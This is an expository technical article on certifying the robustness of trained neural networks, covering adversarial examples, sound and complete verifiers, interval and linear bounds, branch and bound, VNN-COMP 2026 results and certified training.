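# Certifying trained neural networks directly: verification, certified training and randomised smoothing

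## What a certificate about a trained network states

Certifying a neural network means proving statements about how the trained network behaves across a set of inputs, including inputs it has never been run on. A certificate is such a statement together with a proof or a statistical bound computed from the model. For an image classifier, a typical statement is that no change to a particular photograph below a given size will alter the label the network gives it. Some methods analyse the weights of a finished network. Others alter the network's training or design beforehand to make this analysis easier. Randomised smoothing, the main alternative, runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from the outputs.

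### Classifiers, adversarial examples and distance

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns a score, called a logit, for each possible class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction, and the gap between the highest logit and the next is the margin. The network computes the logits from the input through a long chain of arithmetic whose coefficients are its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a set of labelled examples. After training, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so in principle one can prove things about it, much as one can prove that x² + 1 is never negative without trying every x.

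Proofs are useful because a network can label nearly every test image correctly and still fail on images that look the same to a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that an imperceptible, deliberately chosen change to a test image could alter a network's prediction, and called such altered images "adversarial examples". Other networks tended to misclassify them too, even networks with different settings or training data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look identical, only one of which the network labels correctly.

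There are two standard measures of a "small" change. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. If only two pixel values change, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.5. A common test setting for small colour images scales pixel values from 0 to 1 and allows an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.031, so every pixel can change at once, each by up to about 3% of its range.

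The central property is local robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a classifier f ε-robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within radius ε of x, under the chosen distance measure. A certificate of local robustness therefore has to name the model, the input, the distance measure and the radius, because the claim is undefined without all four. The definition doesn't mention the true label, so a robust prediction can still be wrong.

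### Why failed attacks prove nothing

Robustness can be tested with an attack, which searches for an adversarial example within the permitted distance. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at that distance, since anyone can run the network on the altered input and see the label change. But an adversarial example may exist even if the attack fails to find it. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, explain this in terms of bounds. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the decision. Proving robustness requires a lower bound, a size below which no change alters the decision, and no number of failed attacks can provide one.

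Random testing is weaker still. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) compared the smallest change that alters a prediction with the amount of random noise that does so with some fixed probability. For a linear classifier with d input values and typical weights, the noise has to be roughly √d times as large as the smallest change. They extended the result to classifiers whose decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes) is nearly flat close to the input, and their experiments on deep image networks agreed with the predictions. For a colour image with 150,000 values, √d is about 390, so random noise ten times as large as the smallest change that alters the prediction would almost never alter it.

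Directed searches are much better than noise at finding adversarial examples, and for a while researchers treated survival against them as good evidence of robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how poor that evidence could be. It re-examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. The usual attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a slight change to the input does most harm. Seven of the nine defences left those attacks without a usable gradient, so the search stalled even though adversarial examples still existed.

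Athalye and his co-authors adapted their attacks to each defence and, within the limits that the original papers had set, broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, although the figures for three of them leave out an adversarial-training component that the original papers had also proposed. The seventh, tested on the MNIST data set of handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy.

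One of the two defences that did not rely on the effect was adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst altered inputs that a search can find. It held 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031, and the new attacks did not refute its authors' claims. Even so, 47% is only an upper bound on the share of images for which that network is right and robust, because a better search could lower the figure.

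The cycle of defence and attack began earlier and continued afterwards. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts an earlier study that evaded ten detection methods and a later one that broke thirteen further defences, and *Position* (2025) describes the same cycle. Athalye and colleagues point out the underlying asymmetry, that an attacker needs only one successful attack, whereas a defender has to show that none exists. Showing this requires a proof that covers every input in the region.

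### A linear classifier worked by hand

For a linear classifier that proof takes two lines. Let the input be a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), let the weights be (3, 4) and the bias, a constant added at the end, be −2. The score is

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2,

and the classifier predicts class A when the score is positive and class B otherwise. At the input (1, 1) the score is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, so the prediction is A.

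If the input changes by (δ₁, δ₂), the score changes by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and the prediction stays the same as long as the score falls by less than 5. Under ℓ2 distance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the fall to the length of the weight vector times the length of the change. The weight vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a change of length r lowers the score by at most 5r, and no change shorter than 5/5 = 1 can alter the prediction. This bound cannot be improved, because the change (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1, leads to the point (0.4, 0.2), where the score is 0 and the prediction becomes B.

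Under ℓ∞ distance, each coordinate may move by up to ε at the same time. In the worst case both fall by ε, which lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The radius is therefore 5/7, about 0.71, and the boundary point is (2/7, 2/7). For both radii, a proof exists for every smaller ε, but at the radius itself the score can reach zero.

The first certificate covers a disc of inputs and the second covers a square. The square's corners lie at ℓ2 distance 1.01 from (1, 1), just outside the disc, but the disc extends further along each axis. The difference is slight in two dimensions, but in high dimensions it is so large that a radius is of little use without its distance measure. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, an ℓ2 radius of 1 by itself guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/√784, about 0.036.

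With more than two classes, the same division applies to each rival class in turn, and the smallest result is the radius. Hein and Andriushchenko give the general formula: the gap between the two scores, divided by the size of the difference between the two weight vectors, measured in the norm that is dual to the chosen distance. (The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself. The dual of ℓ∞ is the sum of absolute values, hence the 7 above.)

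This picture does not hold for a neural network, because its slope varies from place to place. Hein and Andriushchenko fix a ball around the input, bound the steepest slope of the score gap anywhere inside it, and divide the gap at the input by that bound. The certified radius is the smaller of this quotient and the ball's radius. If the gap is 5 and the slope never exceeds 10 within distance 1, no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the class. The steepest slope is hard to compute exactly, so nearly all work in the field depends on bounding such quantities without overstating the network's robustness.

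### Soundness, completeness and two different questions

The linear example also shows that a bound is safe if it overestimates how fast the score can fall. Suppose that a cruder method takes 7, instead of 5, as the most that the score can fall per unit of ℓ2 distance. The score never falls that fast, so the resulting radius of 5/7 is valid but smaller than it could be. For ε = 0.9 this method has to return "unknown", although the classifier is robust at that distance. Suppose instead that a programming error sets the limit to 4. The method then certifies a radius of 1.25, which is wrong because the change (−0.66, −0.88), whose length is 1.1, lowers the score to −0.5.

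A method is sound if it never certifies a false statement. The version with 7 is sound and the version with 4 is not. A certificate can be trusted only if the method that issued it is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it either proves a true property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may instead return "unknown", which leaves some true properties uncertified. Most practical methods are incomplete because complete verification of common networks is NP-complete, and its running time can grow very quickly with network size.

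The test in Wong and Kolter's *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017) is sound but incomplete. When applied to new inputs, it detects every adversarial example within the chosen distance but may also flag some harmless inputs. If an adversarial example lies within ε of an ordinary image with a different predicted label, the network is not ε-robust at either point, so a sound method cannot certify the adversarial example. The test flags a harmless input when its bound is too loose to certify that input.

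Some methods use random sampling, so their soundness holds only with a certain probability. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, defines a probabilistic verifier as one that rejects a non-robust input with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small number fixed in advance. With α = 0.001, the chance of a false certificate on such an input is at most one in a thousand. This bound does not depend on how an attacker picks the input, because the randomness comes from the method's own sampling.

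Brau and his co-authors distinguish verification from certification, which the literature often conflates. Verification determines whether the network is robust at a given input out to a fixed distance ε. Certification takes only the input and finds some non-zero radius within which the network is robust. In the linear example, verification at ℓ∞ distance 0.5 succeeds because the prediction is stable out to that distance. Certification could correctly return any positive radius below 5/7, though 0.7 is more useful than 0.1.

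A complete verifier can answer the second question by answering the first repeatedly. If the ℓ∞ radius is known to lie between 0 and 1, each call tests the midpoint of the remaining interval. For example, the verifier might find a proof at 0.5, a counterexample at 0.75 and a proof at 0.625. Ten calls narrow the interval to less than 0.001, and its lower end is a valid certificate. The search requires ten verifications, whereas a direct formula requires one division, and the difference matters when a single verification takes minutes.

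Not everyone uses the words this way. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) reserves "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete and calls sound but incomplete methods "certification". To compare two tools by these labels, a reader needs to know which convention each follows.

### Clean accuracy and certified accuracy

A certificate covers one input, so researchers assess a whole network by running the certification method on a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies at that radius. It excludes misclassified inputs, even if their predictions are stable within that radius.

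Certified accuracy can be far lower than clean accuracy. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate on clean images was 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the most damaging direction, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read such images easily. Because the model is linear, no stronger attack exists at that radius, so the exact certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 0.25 is about 1%, compared with a clean accuracy of 98.4%.

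Goodfellow and colleagues trace the collapse to the number of inputs. If n weights have average size m, a shift of ε in every coordinate moves the score by εmn, so hundreds of small changes add up to a large one. The same model illustrates that robustness and certifiability are separate properties, as Brau and colleagues stress. It is as easy to certify as any model could be, yet it is hardly robust. A deep network may be hard to fool even if we cannot prove that it is robust.

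The exact share of images that a deep network classifies both correctly and robustly is usually unknown, but two measurements bound it. Suppose that a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, that the best available attack at radius ε causes errors on 250 of those, and that an incomplete verifier proves robustness for 500 of them. The share then lies between 50%, the certified accuracy, and 65%, the accuracy under attack. The remaining 150 correctly labelled images have withstood the attack but have not been proved robust. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound and a tighter verifier could raise the lower one, but no attack at that radius can change the network's label on the 500 certified images.

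### In what sense a certificate is independent of training

The linear calculation uses only the final weights, the input and the distance measure. The radius of 1 at the input (1, 1) therefore holds whether a careful engineer chose the numbers 3, 4 and −2 or a training run on mislabelled data produced them. Randomised smoothing needs only the model's answers to queries, and its certificate applies to the majority vote over the model's answers to noisy copies of the input.

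Certified training puts computed worst-case bounds into the training loss so that the finished network is easier to certify. The loss affects only the weights, and once training has ended, the verifier computes its bounds afresh from the resulting weights. A bad training run can therefore reduce the number of certificates, even to none, but cannot make any of them false. For example, if a faulty run had left the bias at −6.5 instead of −2, the score at (1, 1) would be 0.5 and the ℓ2 radius 0.1, so a user who needed a radius of 0.5 would get no certificate.

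A certificate is no longer independent of training if it relies on an unchecked number from training. For example, a designer may add a penalty to the loss to keep the network's slope below 5. If the penalty fails and the true slope is 10, a radius obtained by dividing by 5 is twice as large as it should be. The slope bound therefore has to be computed from the finished weights.

The distinction matters most when one party trains the model and another relies on it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a malicious trainer can deliver a classifier that is indistinguishable from a robust one yet has an adversarial example for every input. A sound verifier would still certify nothing false about such a model, but it would be less useful. An efficient verifier that certified only the robust model would distinguish the two,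 so where the result applies, an efficient sound verifier must withhold certificates from both.

Guarantees about the training procedure differ from certificates about a trained network because they describe what would have happened with other training data. Sosnin and colleagues bound the set of all weights that training could have reached if someone had altered the training data within stated limits, which requires reasoning about every training step. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, treat training and prediction as a single function of the training set and the test input, and certify that the predicted label stays the same when an attacker corrupts up to a set number of training examples. They say the most popular approach to such poisoning guarantees is to train many models on different parts or random samples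 of the data and take a vote. Differential privacy is also a property of a procedure: if two data sets differ in one record, the probability of any set of outcomes under one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small δ. Here ε measures privacy leakage, not a radius. Nobody can confirm these guarantees from the final weights alone, so anyone who relies on one must either trust that the training followed the stated procedure or repeat it.

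## Verifying a network as it stands

Most current verifiers start by attacking the network, because a counterexample disproves the property and ends the search. If the attack fails, they compute quick bounds on the output and then tighten them. They split the problem into cases only if the tightened bounds are still too loose, because splitting takes the most computation.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to follow every step:

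y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is an operation that many networks apply after each weighted sum. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a network takes a single number x, and the margin between its predicted class and the only rival is y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The network is robust at x = 0 with radius 1 if y is positive for every x in [−1, 1]. The two ReLU terms add up to |x|, so y = 1.5 − |x|, which is at least 0.5 on this range, and the network is robust. Nobody can simplify a network with thousands of neurons this way, so a verifier has to bound the minimum margin by other means.

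### Stating the property and attacking it

Li and colleagues write robustness as a minimisation problem. For each rival class, they minimise the correct class's logit minus the rival's over all points within the radius. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the network is robust at that input. A complete method finds the sign of this minimum, whereas an incomplete one usually computes only a lower bound, which proves robustness if it is positive.

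Verification tools usually take the property in negated form, as a description of a counterexample. For the small network, this is "x lies between −1 and 1, and y ≤ 0". Finding such an x disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient in small steps and moves any point that leaves the permitted region back to the nearest point inside. From x = 0.5, where y = 1, the search moves right as far as it can, to x = 1, where y = 0.5. The attack fails and shows only that the minimum is at most 0.5.

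On real problems the attack often succeeds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs PGD, tries two kinds of linear bound and then stops. In the competition's main track, it found 1,007 counterexamples and produced 544 proofs, while the winning tool found 1,182 counterexamples and produced 1,982 proofs. On these benchmarks, at least, the more elaborate methods help mainly with proofs.

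### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the proof method that needs the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, starting from the permitted range of the inputs. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the reverse. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with 0.

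In the small network, x lies in [−1, 1] and so does −x. Both ReLU terms therefore lie in [0, 1], and

y ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5.

This bound is sound, but it is negative, so IBP fails to prove a property that is true. Reaching −0.5 would require ReLU(x) = 1 and ReLU(−x) = 1, so x would have to be both 1 and −1. IBP does not rule this out because it bounds each neuron separately and ignores that both depend on the same x. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) explains that the bounds are exact for the first layer of neurons but lose precision from the next layer on because of such dependencies. The errors compound through the layers of a deep network.

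IBP's advantage is speed. For a network with l layers of w neurons each, it needs on the order of lw² operations, about as many as running the network normally.

### Linear relaxations

To keep track of the shared input, a verifier can bound each neuron by straight lines instead of by two numbers. A ReLU needs no approximation if its input is always positive or always negative, because it is then linear. Verifiers call such a neuron stable. If the input t of an unstable neuron ranges from L < 0 to U > 0, then

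max(0, t) ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ U(t − L)/(U − L).

These bounds enclose a triangle with corners at (L, 0), (0, 0) and (U, U), and the true graph of the ReLU runs along its two lower edges. In the small network L = −1 and U = 1 for both neurons, so

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

The two upper bounds add up to 1 because the x terms cancel. Hence y ≥ 0.5, which proves the property, and 0.5 is also the true minimum of y.

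A linear-programming solver can find the best bound that all the triangles in a network allow, but this is slow for large networks. CROWN, a widely used alternative, keeps one line above each neuron and one below. It works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron that has a negative weight in the expression with its upper line and each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line. This gives a linear function of the inputs, whose minimum over a box takes one step to compute. In the small network both ReLU terms have weight −1, so CROWN uses the two upper lines and also gets 0.5.

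CROWN has some freedom in choosing the lower line. Any line αt with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. A second small network shows the effect:

z = 0.25 + ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−2x) − ReLU(x), with x again in [−1, 1].

The true minimum is 0.25, at x = 0. IBP gives −0.75. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the first two ReLU terms, CROWN gives

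z ≥ −0.25 + (2α₁ − 2α₂ − 0.5)x.

If both slopes are 0, the bound is −0.75, no better than IBP. Setting α₁ = 0.25 and α₂ = 0 makes the bracketed term zero and raises the bound to −0.25.

No choice of slopes can raise it further. At x = 0 the triangle for ReLU(x) includes every height from 0 to 0.5, although the true value is 0, so the relaxed problem allows z = −0.25. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over this range, so no method that replaces each neuron separately with a convex set can prove z positive.

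This limit is known as the convex relaxation barrier. Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that it matters in practice. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the finding, the widely used linear relaxations are significantly looser than complete verification. Better slopes or a better linear solver can therefore close only part of the gap. To get past the barrier, a verifier has to consider several neurons jointly or divide the problem into cases.

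### Exact encodings

A ReLU applies one of two linear rules to its input t, so a logical formula can describe it exactly: either t ≥ 0 and the output is t, or t < 0 and the output is 0. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers handle such formulas, which combine logical choices with arithmetic. Given a formula for the network and the conditions for a counterexample, the solver either finds values that satisfy both or proves that none exist.

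Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) expresses the same choice with a variable a that may only be 0 or 1. For a neuron with input t between L and U and output h, the constraints are

h ≥ t, h ≥ 0, h ≤ U·a, and h ≤ t − L(1 − a).

When a = 1, the constraints force h = t, which is possible only if t ≥ 0. When a = 0, they force h = 0 and t ≤ 0. The first small network has two such variables, so there are four combinations. One covers x from 0 to 1 and another covers x from −1 to 0, and the minimum of y is 0.5 in each. The other two allow only x = 0, where y = 1.5. The solver therefore returns exactly 0.5.

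If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve. Liao and colleagues prove that the result is exactly the triangle relaxation. The exact encoding adds only the requirement that each a be 0 or 1, which makes it slow. Liao and colleagues note that even commercial solvers generally fail to produce accurate bounds for networks with hundreds of unstable neurons.

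### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines fast relaxations with exact case splits. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each part separately. It discards every part whose bound proves the property and splits the others again. The verifier has proved the property for the whole problem once no parts remain.

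Suppose the verifier uses only IBP on the first small network and gets a lower bound of −0.5. It then splits the input range at x = 0. On the right half, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], so y ≥ 0.5. By symmetry, the left half has the same bound. IBP now gives the true minimum because both neurons are stable on each half. The same split verifies the second network, which no single-neuron relaxation could do. There, z = 0.25 + x on the right and z = 0.25 − 2x on the left, so z is at least 0.25 on both halves.

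A verifier can split either the input range, as here, or an individual neuron, by considering the cases where its input is positive and negative. Splitting the input range works well when there are few inputs, but for an image with thousands of values, tools generally split neurons. The bound computation then has to include conditions such as "neuron 312 is active", which β-CROWN does efficiently. Other additions tighten the bounds within each case. Cutting planes, for example, are extra inequalities that rule out some of the spurious solutions but no real ones. Another addition, Clip-and-Verify, removes regions that need no further work. In an account reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), its developers say it cut problem size and total running time by more than half in proofs about controller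 stability.

The procedure is complete for ReLU networks because once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer. But 500 unstable neurons have 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of signs, about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, so the procedure is practical only if it can discard most of them early.

### Why the worst case is hard

In the 2017 paper that introduced the solver Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as many other search problems for which no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

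The reason is that a small ReLU network can encode a satisfiability puzzle, in which the task is to decide whether some assignment of 0s and 1s to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. The clause "p or q or not r" fails only if p = q = 0 and r = 1. When the variables are all 0 or 1, ReLU(r − p − q) equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one such term per clause from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause holds. A second output adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, which is 0 if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and positive if any lies in between. The first output can reach 1 while the second is 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

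Approximating the certified radius is also hard. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could certify.

These are worst-case results, and particular instances can be much easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random satisfiability puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

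### The annual competition

Researchers in the field have run VNN-COMP, an annual comparison of verifiers, since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Teams can choose either a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor (GPU), or one with fewer processors and a GPU. In 2026 the eight highest-ranked tools all ran on a machine with a 24 GB GPU.

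A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Timeouts and "unknown" earn nothing, and speed within the time limit doesn't affect the score. If tools disagree, a valid counterexample settles which answer is correct. Each benchmark is a set of related instances. The best tool on a benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others are scored in proportion. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

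| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | Linear bounds with optimised slopes, branch and bound on GPUs, cutting planes |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, MILP, branch and bound on GPUs |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | Zonotopes, with splitting on inputs or neurons |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | SMT-style search that learns from failed cases, combined with bounds |
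| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | Star sets, from approximate to exact |

Zonotopes and star sets are two other ways to describe all the values a layer can take. A zonotope consists of a centre point and a list of error terms. Several neurons can share an error term, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons that intervals lose. A star set describes the values using linear constraints on shared variables, and can be exact for ReLU networks.

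α,β-CROWN had also won the five previous competitions. Vibecheck was new. Its developers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Neither the winner's methods nor most of Vibecheck's are specific to one kind of network, and Ladner and colleagues note that GPU-based linear bounds with branch and bound were again the best approach.

The ranking needs careful reading because every benchmark counts equally, so one with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. Entrants could also set their tools' parameters, so someone who runs a tool on a new network with default settings may see worse results. SuperSimple, which its author intended partly to show what a non-expert could achieve, solved 1,551 instances, a little under half.

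### The scale reached

VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in the main track. Its 18 properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18, while Vibecheck proved 16 and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. α,β-CROWN took 9 to 27 seconds for each of the first 15 and 17 to 19 minutes for each of the last three. The result shows that verification can run on a network of this size. It gives little information about how robust the network is, because the competition report describes which pixels may change but not by how much.

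Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies computed values together and applies functions other than ReLU. The competition's two vision transformers have only 2 and 3 layers and about 70,000 parameters each, and their designers simplified them further by changing the normalisation between layers. They correctly classify about 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images. Verifiers had 100 seconds per image to prove robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, the smallest change in a pixel value that an ordinary image file can record.

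α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. These shares are not certified accuracies. The benchmark's designers had already removed images for which an attack succeeded and images that a simple CROWN-like method could easily verify, so only the difficult middle remained.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 and received the top score on this benchmark, but there is good reason to doubt that figure. The published times for the first 137 instances, many of which no other tool solved, are all between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The competition penalises a false proof only if someone produces a counterexample, and this benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers because they filtered out the images with known counterexamples. The 123 proofs from α,β-CROWN are the safer measure of what verifiers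 can do here. Leaving out ACT's result would raise the scores of both leading tools without changing their order.

### Properties other than robustness

These methods can also verify properties other than local robustness. If extra layers can compute whether a property holds, a verifier can treat the network and those layers as one larger network and bound its final output. Many of the competition's benchmarks work this way.

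Monotonicity is a simple case. A network that estimates how many rows a database query will match should not give a lower estimate when the query becomes broader. To verify this, one takes two copies of the network, with inputs x and x′ where x′ is at least as large as x, and proves that the second output is never smaller than the first. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances of a benchmark that mixes such properties with limits on prediction error. Another benchmark, which also includes monotonicity, tests networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Seven tools settled all 62 instances, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

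Verification can also show that a network lacks a property. ACAS Xu is a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The 2026 competition set 50 monotonicity properties for these networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all of them. For an older set of 186 ACAS Xu problems, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

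Verification of a network that controls a machine usually aims to prove stability. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, rather like energy, that must keep falling as the system moves towards rest. If it falls from every state in a region, the system settles down from anywhere in that region. One benchmark combines a controller, a Lyapunov function and the motion of a small drone in a single ReLU network with six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 80 instances, proving 68 and refuting 12, whereas PyRAT proved none. The drone's motion is approximated by a neural network, so the proofs hold for that approximation. Applying them to a real drone requires a separate argument that the two are close enough.

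A related benchmark covers the entire bounded range of states instead of a small region around one input. The task is to check whether a learned safety condition keeps the system within its constraints and continues to hold once it is met. The leading tools proved six of the 12 instances and refuted the other six.

### Small networks that resist verification

Size is a poor guide to difficulty. Liao and colleagues argue that the competition had for years concentrated on instances that tools can solve within tens of seconds. (The 2026 edition added harder ones, including a benchmark of certifiably trained networks on which the winner solved 38 of 60.) They ran α,β-CROWN on networks that nobody had trained with verification in mind, first with a limit of 10 seconds per image and then with about half an hour. Four of their seven networks give the picture:

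| Network and ℓ∞ radius | ReLU neurons | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified, 10 s limit | Verified, 2,000 s limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100, 0.026 | 500 | 99% | 90% | 33% | 40% |
| MNIST 6×500, 0.035 | 3,000 | 100% | 94% | 41% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 convolutional, 2/255 | 16,634 | 78% | 62% | 34% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, 8/255 | 107,496 | 29% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

For the smallest network, half of all images remain undecided because the attack fails to fool the network but the verifier cannot prove that no attack would succeed. Giving the verifier 200 times as long raises the share of images verified by only seven percentage points. The number of cases that branch and bound can process grows in proportion to the time available, but the number it must process grows exponentially with the number of neurons it has to split. Other complete methods did little better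 on this network. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, a full MILP encoding also verified 40% of images, and the best alternative, nnenum, verified 49% at an average of more than 80 minutes per image.

Liao and colleagues solve many small exact problems instead of a few enormous ones. Their tool first runs α,β-CROWN briefly to deal with the easy images. For the rest, it computes tight bounds for each neuron in turn with a small MILP, in which only a few important ReLUs get the exact encoding and the others keep the triangle. To choose the important ones, it solves a single linear program and uses the solution to estimate how much each exact encoding would improve the bound. This needs about a sixth as many whole-number variables as an earlier selection rule for the same accuracy. Across the six hard networks, the share of undecided images fell from 20–58% to 8–15%, with average times of about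 46 to 420 seconds per image. The largest of these networks has around two million parameters, far fewer than VGG-16.

The ResNet in the last row is the exception. It has over 200 times as many neurons as the smallest network, yet α,β-CROWN settled every image in about two seconds on average. Its developers trained it to be easy to verify, and it classifies only 29% of images correctly.

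## Training a network so that its robustness can be proved

A verifier can prove much more about one network than about another of the same size, mostly because of how they were trained. Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the loss, which steers the weights towards values for which those bounds are tight. This usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

### Underestimating and overestimating the worst loss

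Training minimises a loss, a number that is small when the correct class wins clearly. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy. If mᵢ is the correct class's logit minus the logit of rival class i, then

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)).

With a single rival class, a margin of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.20, and a margin of −0.5, which means a wrong answer, gives 0.97.

Robust training replaces the loss at each training input x with the worst loss within the radius. It looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over all training examples, of

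max L(f_θ(x′), c), taken over all x′ within ℓ∞ distance ε of x,

where c is the correct class. This is called a min-max objective, because training minimises over the weights a quantity that is itself a maximum over inputs. Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, and a run of 160 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would need eight million such computations. In practice everyone approximates it.

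Adversarial training runs an attack and minimises L_adv, the loss at the worst input the attack finds. L_adv is a lower bound on the maximum loss, because the attack may miss a worse input. Certified training uses an incomplete verifier to compute a lower bound on every mᵢ, then puts those bounds into the formula for L to get an upper bound on the maximum loss.

For the small network from the previous section, y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x in [−1, 1], the true minimum margin is 0.5, so the worst loss is 0.47. An attack that stopped early, at x = 0.8, would underestimate this loss as 0.40. IBP's lower bound on the margin is −0.5, which overestimates the loss as 0.97.

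Adversarial training produces networks that are hard to fool, but it does not make their robustness easier to prove. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, applied it to CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network used in most studies of certified training. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the network correctly classified 88.2% of unaltered test images and 73.3% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Branch and bound, with up to ten minutes per image, certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The network may well be robust on most of the other images that withstood the attacks, but nobody can prove it with a reasonable amount of computation.

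### The IBP loss and the flatter function it produces

The simplest certified loss, L_IBP, uses interval bounds. To see what it does to a network, let the two output weights of the small example vary together:

y = 1.5 − w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(−x) = 1.5 − w|x|.

On [−1, 1] the true minimum is 1.5 − w, whereas IBP gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 2w. With w = 1, the true minimum is 0.5 and the IBP bound is −0.5, so the property is true but IBP cannot prove it. With w = 0.7, the true minimum rises to 0.8 and the IBP bound to 0.1, which is enough to prove the property.

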